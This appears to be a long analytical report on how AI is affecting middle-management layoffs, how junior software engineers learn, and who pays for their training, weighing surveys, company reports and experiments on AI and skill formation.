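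Many of the people who lost their jobs at Amazon were engineers, although Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) called it the latest company to target managers. NDTV reported that filings in four US states cover more than 4,700 of the October cuts, about a third of the total, and that nearly 40% of these were engineering jobs. Huxiu's *2026年Q1全球科技裁员近半归因AI，中层管理者成重灾区* (2026) claims that 78% of the 30,000 cuts fell on middle managers, which it defines as Amazon's levels 5 to 7. Those levels also include engineers who manage nobody, so 78% is too high for managers alone.

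Galetti wrote in January that announcing broad reductions every few months was "not our plan". Amazon made smaller cuts in the autumn. In early October, it cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs, mainly in the division that runs its shopping website, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). It cut hundreds more at the end of the month, according to *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs* (Miller, 2026).

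In December, Amazon again cut fewer than 1,000 jobs, in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Amazon denied that AI was behind the cuts (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*). News reports identify these cuts by division, not rank, so they reveal little about managers.

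### Block, Cloudflare and GitLab

The payments company Block cut about 40% of its workforce, according to the investor Tunguz. The layoff was general, so if Block spread the cuts evenly, it lost about 40% of its managers without becoming any flatter. Tunguz writes that most organisations instead keep the same number of staff and hire fewer people than planned.

A layoff at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, comes closer to a cut aimed at coordination work. The company laid off about 20% of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue, so a simple shortage of customers is unlikely to be the reason. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the "vast majority" of those dismissed were "measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue accounting. He said the company had kept its "builders", such as engineers, and had a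 record number of open jobs. The "measurers" category is too broad to show how many managers were laid off.

*AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) also lists Meta, Citigroup, CrowdStrike and GitLab among the firms whose reorganisations have contributed to the debate about AI and management. *משרות נחתכות ושכבות ניהול נעלמות* (Walla, 2026) adds Visa and Uber. GitLab reportedly removed up to three layers of management, but a firm can remove layers without losing many managers. In the earlier example of 4,096 engineers and a span of 8, the top two layers contained only nine people.

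### AI as the stated reason

Technology firms worldwide laid off 78,557 people in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed nearly half of the cuts to AI, according to Huxiu. That share is based on the firms' own explanations, which may not be accurate. Amazon's executives, for example, gave quite different accounts of how much AI mattered within two days. A firm can blame AI to make a layoff look like progress when it is really correcting past over-hiring. It may also have reason to deny AI's role, for example if it wants its remaining staff to use AI without fearing for their jobs.

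Outright replacement may be less common than it appears from the tally, since very few of the companies in Anthropic's interviews described eliminating anyone's position. But the interviews covered all kinds of staff, so they don't show how often firms replaced managers.

AI can also lead firms to cut managers even when it does none of the managers' work. Axios said it was unclear whether AI was replacing managers' work, and suggested that firms were cutting managers to save money while spending huge sums on AI. Amazon was spending heavily on AI when it made its October 2025 cuts. A manager dismissed to pay for data centres has not been displaced in the sense used here, because no machine has taken over the work. The remaining staff still have to do it or leave it undone.

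### Manager numbers across firms

Figures that cover many firms show fewer openings for managers and more people reporting to some of them. Most of these changes began before agents:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US adverts for middle managers | Peak in April 2022 | 42% lower in late 2025 |
| Managerial positions | May 2022 | 6.1% fewer in May 2025 |
| Middle managers' share of layoffs | 20% in 2019 | 32% in 2023 |
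| Average direct reports per US manager | 10.9 in 2024 | 12.1 in 2025 |
| Median direct reports per US manager | Five to six | Five to six |

The figure for job adverts comes from Revelio Labs, as reported by Quartz. Adverts peaked seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and measuring from that peak makes the fall look larger. Adverts have also fallen much more than the number of managers, because employment reacts slowly to a drop in hiring. The 6.1% fall in positions comes from an AEEN press release, *The trend towards delayering to gain agility*. Live Data Technologies calculated it from employment records.

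Adverts for entry-level and operational jobs fell by no more than 14% and then recovered, which the press release presents as evidence that firms were eliminating management posts in particular. But many of those jobs are outside offices. By Tunguz's figures, openings of all kinds in technology were still 45% below their 2022 peak in 2026, so the fall in adverts for managers doesn't stand out in that sector.

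AI probably explains little of the general fall in job adverts. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in adverts at firms or in industries that used more AI. However, they counted adverts for all jobs together, so they could have missed a fall that affected only managers.

Live Data also found that managers made up a larger share of layoffs in 2023, which is good evidence that firms were targeting them. These layoffs are not evidence about the effects of agents, because useful agents did not yet exist.

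Harter's *Span of Control* describes the surveys by the polling company Gallup that produced the figures for direct reports. The average rose in 2025 mainly because the share of teams with 25 or more people grew by two percentage points. An average can rise this way while most managers see no change. Suppose nine managers have six reports each and a tenth has 30. The average is 8.4. If the tenth manager's team grows to 42, the average rises to 9.6, but the median is still six. In Gallup's data, 37% of managers had fewer than five reports and only 13% had 25 or more.

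Harter also cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics ratio of roughly one manager for every 11.5 employees. A single ratio can't show a trend. Even a series of them would be a poor measure of how many layers firms have removed, because US occupational statistics sort most managers by field, such as computing or finance, and not by their place in the hierarchy.

In a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41% said their company had cut management layers in the past year. The share of companies that did so could be different, because large companies have more employees to survey. Respondents may also have said yes if their company removed one layer in a single department. In a later Korn Ferry survey of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries, 42% reported fewer management posts over two years, according to InternetUA's *Компанії масово скорочують керівників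 через ШІ* (2026). The surveys show that such cuts are common, but their questions differ too much to show whether the cuts have become more common.

For software, the most direct evidence is a 2026 survey of 600 engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Over the previous year, 29% had gained direct reports and 22% had gained teams. O'Reilly also reports that 63% had taken on wider responsibilities, and that AI had not reduced the demands on their time. If agents were already doing much of the routine work of management, they should have offset some of this extra load, but they seem not to have.

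### AI adoption and layers

Two studies link AI to flatter firms, but neither concerns agents. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) inferred the layers of 3,128 US public firms from employees' online résumés. If people often move from job A to job B but rarely back, B probably ranks above A, and if they move in both directions, the jobs are probably in the same layer. By this method, the average firm had about ten layers, and hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023.

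The researchers then compared each firm's number of layers with the share of its job adverts that concerned AI. When that share rose by ten percentage points, a firm had about 6% fewer layers, or roughly half a layer fewer in a firm with ten layers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% fewer layers to slightly more, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual level. Ewens and Giroud acknowledge that their tests lack power because the number of layers in a firm rarely changes much. Farach cites the result as coming from more than 3,100 firms, but this part of the study covers only 1,491.

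Their other results support Jassy's explanation that growth creates layers. After Covid-19 raised demand for drug companies' products, the number of layers at those companies rose by about 4% relative to other firms, or closer to 3% after adjusting for company size. If rapid growth adds layers, some of the later flattening in technology may have resulted from the end of a boom.

The second study, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025), found that firms investing in AI came to employ a larger share of juniors and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite for juniors at firms that adopted generative AI. Babina and colleagues studied older forms of AI, which evidently affected juniors differently, so their result for middle managers may not apply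 to agents either.

### Gartner's prediction

In 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by the end of 2026, a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and cut more than half of their middle-management jobs. With less than a month to go, the forecast looks much too high, although none of the surveys above directly measures how many organisations have done this.

If a fifth of organisations, with a typical number of managers each, had removed half of their middle managers, the total number of middle managers would have fallen by at least 10%. Live Data found a 6.1% fall among managers over three years, from all causes. The comparison is rough because Live Data's records end in May 2025 and Gartner's fifth of organisations could be mostly small ones with few managers.

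In October 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reported on a survey of 775 leaders in several countries by the Conference Board, a business research group. Only 38% expected AI adoption to reduce the number of middle managers at all, and 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders. If most leaders did not expect to lose any middle managers, it is hard to believe that a fifth of organisations had already removed more than half of theirs. In June, Goldman likewise described flattening as "far from mainstream" and concentrated in technologically advanced companies.

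The leaders' expectations still suggest that more cuts may follow. Only 4% expected fewer top executives, so the leaders, who decide on the cuts, mostly expect them to fall on employees below that level.

### The managers who remain

Firms with more managers often perform better. Gusto found higher productivity in industries with more managers. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers had higher profit margins and steadier share prices than similar firms, but also higher overheads and less revenue per employee. Neither comparison shows that managers cause the better results, because profitable firms can afford more managers.

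Employers also expect more from the managers they still hire. Revelio Labs reported in March 2026 that the share of middle-management job adverts listing leadership skills had risen by 3.2 percentage points in a year, more than for senior executives or juniors. Managers may also influence how employees view AI. In a Microsoft survey that O'Reilly cites, employees whose managers actively used AI were more likely to find it valuable, and their trust in agents was 30 points higher. Microsoft sells AI tools, and the survey relies on employees' own reports.

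Many of the remaining managers are struggling. In a Gartner survey that Fortune (2026) cites, 75% of human-resources leaders said managers were overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. In Korn Ferry's later survey, 55% of managers reported exhaustion, and 39% of employees said a shortage of managers left them without direction. These surveys can't separate the effect of supervising more people from the effects of other pressures, such as tight budgets.

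Turner (2026), in *The middle manager cuts saving you millions today will cost you everything*, describes a technology company that cut 70% of its engineering managers in 2024 and saved $3.2 million. One vice-president ended up with 47 direct reports, and the best senior engineer resigned because nobody knew what she was working on. Readers cannot check the story because the company is unnamed, and Turner runs a consulting firm that advises on such problems.

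Gallup's research suggests that large teams can work if their members regularly get meaningful feedback from their manager. Across seven studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, whatever the size of their team. Among the rest, one in four were engaged. However, engaged employees may simply rate their manager's feedback more highly. Gallup also sells training for managers, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

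The feedback takes time, though. Harter suggests a weekly conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each person. The typical manager also spends 40% of the week on work other than managing, which leaves 24 hours out of 40:

| Direct reports | Hours of conversation a week | Share of the time left for managing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5–3 | 6–13% |
| 12 | 3–6 | 13–25% |
| 25 | 6–13 | 26–52% |
| 50 | 13–25 | 52–104% |

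O'Reilly reports that some firms have experimented with 50 people per manager. Even if agents wrote every progress report, these conversations could take up all of such a manager's time. In practice, the manager would probably hold fewer of them, and juniors would lose the most because they depend most on a manager's guidance.

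## How engineers gain expertise, and what AI does to learning

Junior engineers learn from the work and from the people who check it. An agent can take over the work and answer many of the questions that juniors used to bring to colleagues. In most experiments published in 2026, people who let AI write their code understood less of it afterwards, though some ways of using AI seem to avoid this problem.

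### How a beginner becomes a senior

Beginners learn the tools and the code by making small fixes. Debugging then teaches them how the parts of a system depend on one another, because they have to read a lot of code and rule out several wrong explanations before finding the fault. In code review, colleagues point out mistakes that the tests missed. When a system fails, beginners watch senior engineers decide which clues to trust and what to switch off. Beginners who do well get larger tasks, and eventually they choose the design and are responsible for the result.

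One Korean senior told Yu and Moon that he did minor work exactly as instructed and studied tutorials on his own, and that his seniors then trusted him with harder tasks. Education researchers call this "legitimate peripheral participation", in which newcomers learn mainly by taking part, starting with low-risk work at the edge of a group and moving gradually towards its centre.

Yu and Moon also draw on two theories of why difficulty helps people learn. According to Kapur's theory of productive failure, people who first try and fail to solve an unfamiliar problem understand it better than people who get the explanation at the start. Bjork's "desirable difficulties" are conditions that slow learners down but help them remember a skill and use it elsewhere. If these theories are right, smooth early work is a poor sign of learning, and a beginner who gets working code from an agent straight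 away misses the failures they would learn most from.

Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues in *The Skill Code* (2024) that skill depends on challenge, complexity and connection. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he defined challenge as working close to the limit of one's ability, complexity as understanding the wider system around a task, and connection as trust and respect between expert and novice. An agent can weaken all three by doing the hard part of a task, finding a fault without the junior engineer having to read the surrounding code, and answering questions the junior would otherwise have discussed with a senior engineer.

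### Trainee surgeons and robots

Beane's main evidence comes from surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years observing robotic and traditional operations at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs a trainee's help. With a surgical robot, an expert at a console can operate alone. Trainees got 10 to 20 times less practice on robotic operations, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). When they got a turn, surgeons corrected them constantly and often took back the controls. Many trainees qualified to use the robot but lacked the skill to use it well.

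A minority of trainees did learn, by specialising in robotics early at the expense of their general training, rehearsing with simulators and videos, and operating with little of the supervision the rules required. Beane calls this "shadow learning" because it happened out of sight and against the profession's norms. He found that it produced overly narrow specialists and that the supply of experts fell relative to demand. He warned in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (The Conversation, 2018) that the same could happen wherever technology makes a trainee's involvement optional.

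Beane (2025), in *How Engineers Actually Use GenAI*, applied to software the idea that automation lets an expert handle more of a problem alone, which leaves less reason to involve a junior. He also presented two weeks of records from nine developers at an Australian bank, in which AI wrote about 25.1 million characters and the developers wrote 3.4 million. These records don't measure learning, and he called a sample of nine "just suggestive". He runs a company that analyses how developers use AI.

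The comparison with surgery has limits. A beginner with a laptop can write and break programs at home with almost no risk, while a trainee surgeon can't practise on patients at home. But beginners can't get access at home to a large, old system with real users, or to people who know how it fails. Surgeons using the robot also still did the operating, so hospitals still needed all the skills that trainees were failing to learn. Agents do part of the engineer's job, so some of the practice that beginners lose may be in skills that firms no longer need.

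### What agents take away

Agents don't affect every stage of a junior's training equally:

| Stage | What disappears when an agent does the task | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks | The commercial reason to give them to a beginner | A few tasks that the firm sets aside for training |
| Debugging | The search for the cause, including the wrong guesses | Faults that agents can't fix, and practice by hand |
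| Having code reviewed | Comments on the beginner's own reasoning | Explaining and defending the agent's code to a reviewer |
| Watching others handle failures | Routine repairs, which agents now make | Serious failures, if seniors let beginners watch |
| Wider responsibility | Some of the small steps between easy and hard work | Larger tasks, perhaps sooner, with agents doing the coding |

The loss of debugging practice is probably the most serious, because engineers need the same skill to notice when an agent is wrong. Juniors may also learn little from code review if they pass the reviewer's comments straight to the agent, even though the code improves.

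### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI helps or hinders developers learning something new. They recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to see their code and write the complete answer.

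Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read code that used it and find errors in that code.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical AI user would score below roughly three-quarters of the developers who worked without AI. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All the AI users completed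 both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

Results within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers by what they did:

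| Use of AI | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

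The 12 developers in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged 33%. Asking for explanations took little extra time, since even the slowest of the high-scoring groups took less than five minutes longer than the developers who delegated everything. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked more questions may have been the more curious or able ones, who would have scored well anyway.

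The trial provides weaker evidence about beginners than its subject suggests. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and only four participants had been coding for three years or less, although the gap appeared at every level of experience. Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so it could not measure what they remembered a month later. They also received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study, though many juniors with a deadline are in a similar position.

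Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because users spend less time working out what to ask. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme, so the finding goes against the company's commercial interest.

### Agents and tutors

Newer experiments support their expectation about agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understood code they had just produced with an agent, then had them extend it without one. Novices' code was as accurate as experts', but they understood it less well. Agent users extended their code about as accurately as other participants, because starting with better code made up for understanding it less. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and colleagues, possibly the same experiment, in which 54 students built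 a website. Those who used an agent remembered much less about their code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot.

A trial with 55 programming students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found a similar trade-off between output and memory. Students with AI scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for those without it. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group 53%, and the group without AI still scored higher when the researchers tested both groups again. This may be partly because the students without AI spent longer with the code, averaging 11.4 minutes on one task compared with 5.9 for the AI users.

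AI designed to teach has done better. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares several trials, including one with 839 Turkish school pupils learning mathematics. Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the control group but then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without AI. Pupils whose version had rules that made it act like a tutor scored almost the same as the control group on the exam.

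Restrictions don't always help, though. The same paper reports an experiment in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 63% of the others. Restricted access produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Students in that experiment earned rewards for their exam results, which may have encouraged them to use AI to learn rather than just to finish their work.

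In some subjects AI can match or beat human teaching. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Both trials concern knowledge that teachers can write down, so they provide little evidence of how well AI can teach the tacit knowledge that juniors pick up at work.

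*AI Cosmos* (2026) comes closer to software work. It randomly assigned 54 people to use an ordinary AI assistant, an AI teacher, or a simulation in which they wrote, ran and debugged programs with AI support. A week later, participants faced two new programming problems that required variations on what they had practised. Those who had used the simulation improved most, whether their starting scores were high or low. The researchers were testing their own system and had no group without AI, so the trial shows only that the simulation taught better than the other two tools.

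Making people explain code seems to slow them somewhat but reduce quality only slightly. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), one group of novices had to explain AI-written code before they could continue. They took longer than novices with unrestricted AI but less time than those who worked by hand, and their programs scored 89% for functionality, compared with 92% for the unrestricted group.

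A learner's habits may matter as much as the tool. Azimi (2026), in *AI literacy over tool design*, randomly assigned 33 master's students to use either an AI study coach or any AI tools they liked for seven weeks. In both groups, students who had made their own rules about when to use AI did better, though stronger students may be more likely to make such rules.

### Anthropic's staff in 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared that their skills were fading as they delegated more work to AI. One explained that engineers who debug a hard problem by hand also read documents and code that don't directly help solve it, and so learn how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so engineers who use it miss this learning.

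The report describes a related "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but heavy use of Claude may weaken those skills. One engineer described a proposal from Claude as clever in a dangerous way, like the idea of a very talented junior, and said that only someone with experience would have spotted the problem. A senior colleague who had learned to program "the hard way" was not worried about losing such judgement, but thought a beginner would need a lot of deliberate effort to develop it. Some engineers now occasionally solve problems without Claude to stay in practice.

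Employees also now take their questions to Claude first. One sent it 80–90% of the questions they might once have asked colleagues, though about half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often, but believed they got better answers and learned faster. Juniors may therefore have less contact with seniors without learning less about code, at least for questions that Claude can answer.

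Others saw no problem. One engineer said that AI sped up learning by making ideas easier to test. Another admitted to losing skills but said they were no longer needed, and a third doubted that coding would ever go back to the way it was.

These are the employees' opinions, and nobody tested their skills. Their replies weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Models have also improved greatly since the survey, when more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

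Developers elsewhere also report learning with AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% of whom described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Developers were also writing down their tacit knowledge as standards and background information to guide AI. Beginners could read those notes too, which might make some of that knowledge easier to pass on. But Choudhuri found that AI supplied skill faster than it could reliably judge its own work, so developers still had to judge it.

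### Beginners in South Korea and Brazil

All eight students and recent graduates whom Yu and Moon interviewed in March 2026 said that AI had spared them much of the struggle in their coursework. One got the same grade in two similar courses, though he had used ChatGPT heavily in only one of them. He felt that he had mainly become better at using ChatGPT in that course and had studied much more in the other. If he is right, grades are no longer a reliable measure of how much a student has learned.

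He had first tried to do his assignments without AI, but his classmates used it and got nearly perfect scores, so he gave in. The others felt similar pressure. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

One senior, the start-up founder who credited his own growth to drudgery, had let many of his juniors go in the second half of 2025. He saw no effect on productivity and doubted that a junior could do anything better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription. A firm's current output would not show a loss of future seniors, and he acknowledged that this loss was a serious problem without a solution. Another senior thought a senior's real advantage was knowing how *not* to do things, and that juniors could no longer learn this from bad examples.

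*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil who already had jobs. They said that whether they used AI depended mainly on whether they could check the result. They used it for page layouts, tests and standard database operations, and avoided it for architecture and for business rules, such as how a bank calculates a fee. One junior did let AI implement a business rule that he didn't understand. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo the change.

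Nearly all of the juniors stopped asking seniors how to write something and instead asked whether what they had written fitted the company's rules or the system's design. These are better questions, but Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may have to ask juniors about the basics, since juniors no longer bring them up.

Employers increasingly want juniors who can judge code, but juniors used to develop that judgement by writing it. Bastos and Ribeiro call this a "formative paradox". Some of the Brazilian participants tried to protect their learning by refusing to use code they didn't understand, asking AI to explain its output, or writing code by hand for practice. This had little to do with experience, since an intern four months into the job was among the most careful.

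The participants may have described themselves too favorably. Almost all said that AI makes people dependent, but almost all denied that it had happened to them. One said he could do anything with AI and much less without it, which is hard to reconcile with using it only for work he could check.

Interviews like these are good at revealing how people could lose skills, including causes that a short experiment would miss, such as pressure from classmates. They can't show how common the loss is or how large. Both teams found participants partly through their own contacts, and neither compared them with beginners who had no AI. Neither team tested anyone's ability, either, and people are poor judges of gaps in their own knowledge. One student said, "I don't know what I don't know." The Korean participants had also not yet started their careers, so the study's evidence about junior jobs comes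 from seniors.

Tests without AI can reveal such gaps. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to in-person contests that ban AI. On Codeforces, a programmer who uses AI to practise better can produce the same work as one who uses it to avoid practising. Yao found patterns consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of programmer and excluding the second. However, competitive programmers are an unusual group, and Yao did not assign anyone to use AI in a particular way.

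### Whether directing agents takes coding experience

All this matters less if people can direct agents well without having learned to code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

Claude judged from each transcript whether the user had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified successes 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Counting partial successes, the software group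 succeeded 89% of the time and everyone else 88%.

Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing any Python. These rates are adjusted for the type and estimated value of the task, among other things:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
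|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success rises by at least 13 points from novice to intermediate level, and by no more than five points after that. A working knowledge of the task therefore gives most of the benefit, which weakens the argument that only people with long experience can direct agents.

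The ratings could exaggerate the value of expertise. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of a novice was that Claude often corrected the user. Someone whose session went badly for other reasons might therefore have looked like a novice.

The comparison of occupations has a different weakness, because people in different jobs attempt different tasks. A lawyer's program for finding missing clauses in contracts may be much easier to get right than an engineer's change to a payment system with millions of users, but both count as successes if the tests pass. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, or whether it was secure or easy to maintain, which are the qualities firms rely on senior engineers for most. Novices in *(Im)Paired Programming* also produced accurate code that they didn't fully understand.

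Much of software delivery, moreover, consists of engineering problems. Finding out why a database slows down under heavy use requires knowledge of databases, which engineers have usually gained through junior work. Legal or accounting expertise is no substitute. The study therefore suggests that people in other fields can now make many of their own tools, but not that software companies can do without engineers who understand their systems.

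If a working knowledge is enough to direct an agent, a beginner might become useful sooner than before. A report of an industry retreat, which Willison quoted in February 2026, argued that AI shortens the early period in which a junior costs a firm more than he or she contributes, and that juniors use AI better because they have no old habits to unlearn. Participants were more worried about mid-level engineers hired during the long boom, who may never have learned the fundamentals. The quoted passage gives no data for these claims, and a junior who becomes productive sooner with AI has not necessarily learned faster.

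## Who pays for training, and whether senior engineers will run short

At first, a junior engineer usually costs an employer more than he or she produces. Firms used to recover most of that cost from the junior's work, but agents now do much of this work for far less. Every firm needs senior engineers, yet each can save money by leaving the training to others.

### General and firm-specific skills

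In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from firm-specific training, which helps only at the firm that provides it. For a junior engineer, learning to trace the cause of a database failure is general training, while learning why the company's billing system has a special rule for Norwegian customers is firm-specific.

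Suppose training raises an engineer's yearly output from 100 to 150. If the skill is specific, other firms would still pay only 100, so the employer can pay 120 and keep 30 a year to cover the cost of training. If the skill is general, a rival would pay up to 150, and the employer has to match that or lose the engineer, recovering nothing in either case. Becker's theory therefore implies that firms won't pay for general training and that workers must pay for it themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn.

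Much of a senior engineer's skill is useful at other firms, which makes poaching a serious risk for software firms that train juniors. An essay on the programming blog emptysqua.re describes this training as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone uses a shared resource but nobody has enough reason to maintain it. One answer would be contracts that tie graduates to an employer for several years in return for training, so that firms that refused to train would find few people to poach. The essay warns that such contracts would also reduce profits, pay and output, and argues that Silicon Valley overtook the Boston area largely because engineers in California could change jobs easily.

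In practice, competitors don't poach every engineer a firm trains. Some engineers stay for their colleagues or because they don't want to move, and their knowledge of the firm's own systems is worth less elsewhere. Firms can therefore recover some, but not all, of what they spend on training.

### What a junior's work is worth

Juniors' work used to cover most of the remaining cost of training them. A law firm could charge clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, according to Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent. Those fees paid the lawyer's salary while the lawyer learned the trade. Software firms seldom bill for juniors by the hour, but they also relied on juniors to do useful work, such as fixing small bugs, while learning.

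Suppose a junior costs a firm 100 during training, produces work worth 80, and later repays the other 20 by staying for a while at slightly less than the market wage. If an agent can then do the same work for 5, no firm would pay more than 5 for the junior's output, even though it hasn't changed.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the junior | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the junior's work | 80 | 5 |
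| Gap during training | 20 | 95 |
| Later repayment | 20 | 20 |
| Cost that nobody covers | 0 | 75 |

If the firm bears the remaining 75, it is at a disadvantage to rivals that use agents and hire their seniors from elsewhere. The junior could bear it instead by accepting lower pay. If 80 of the original 100 was pay and 20 was seniors' time, pay would have to fall to 5, and only people with savings or wealthy parents could live on that. A bank is unlikely to lend the difference, because it can't repossess an engineer's skills if the loan goes bad. The government could also pay. If nobody does, the firm doesn't hire the junior, and years later the firms that need a senior engineer and can't find one bear the cost.

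Garicano calls this the "AI-Becker problem". Firms have always had a reason to underinvest in general training, but junior work used to make up for it.

The example assumes that the junior does only what the agent can do alone. If an agent produces 80 alone and 160 with a junior directing it, the junior adds 80, and the old exchange still works. The exchange depends on how much a person adds to the agent's output, and how much more that person could add once trained.

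### How long training pays

Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this exchange in *Training in the Age of AI*. A junior has no money to pay for training, can't make a binding promise to pay later, and can leave at any time with everything learned so far. The employer therefore teaches gradually and profits from the junior's work in the meantime. AI has two opposing effects. It does the simplest tasks almost for free, so a junior must know more before being useful. It also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and employers more to gain from teaching them.

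Their main result is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person working with AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile. *Training in the Age of AI* now compares the trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, rather than with AI alone. Such a novice produces barely more than AI, so the ratio is almost the same.

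A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Let a senior's yearly output be 1, and let *r* be the rate at which people discount the future. A junior who has learned a fraction *x* of the senior's skill could leave and earn *x* a year. Suppose the junior earns nothing until training ends and then earns 1 a year. With *s* years of training left, staying is just worthwhile if

*x* = *e*^(−*rs*).

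The employer keeps the junior's output during training. If training lasts *T* years and the discount rate is *r*, that output is worth *T* × *e*^(−*rT*) at the outset. This value is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*, in which case the junior starts with 1/*e*, or 37%, of the senior's skill. The employer teaches that much at once for free and the rest in exchange for work. At a discount rate of 20%, which is high but can allow for the risk that the junior leaves for some other reason, training lasts five years.

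If AI alone produces less than 37% of a senior's output, the junior outperforms it from the first day and the plan doesn't change. If AI produces more, the employer first has to bring the junior up to AI's level for nothing, and has less left to sell:

| Senior's output divided by AI's | Length of training | Employer's gain compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5 years | 100% |
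| 2 | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 73% |
| 1.25 | 1.1 years | 49% |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 24% |

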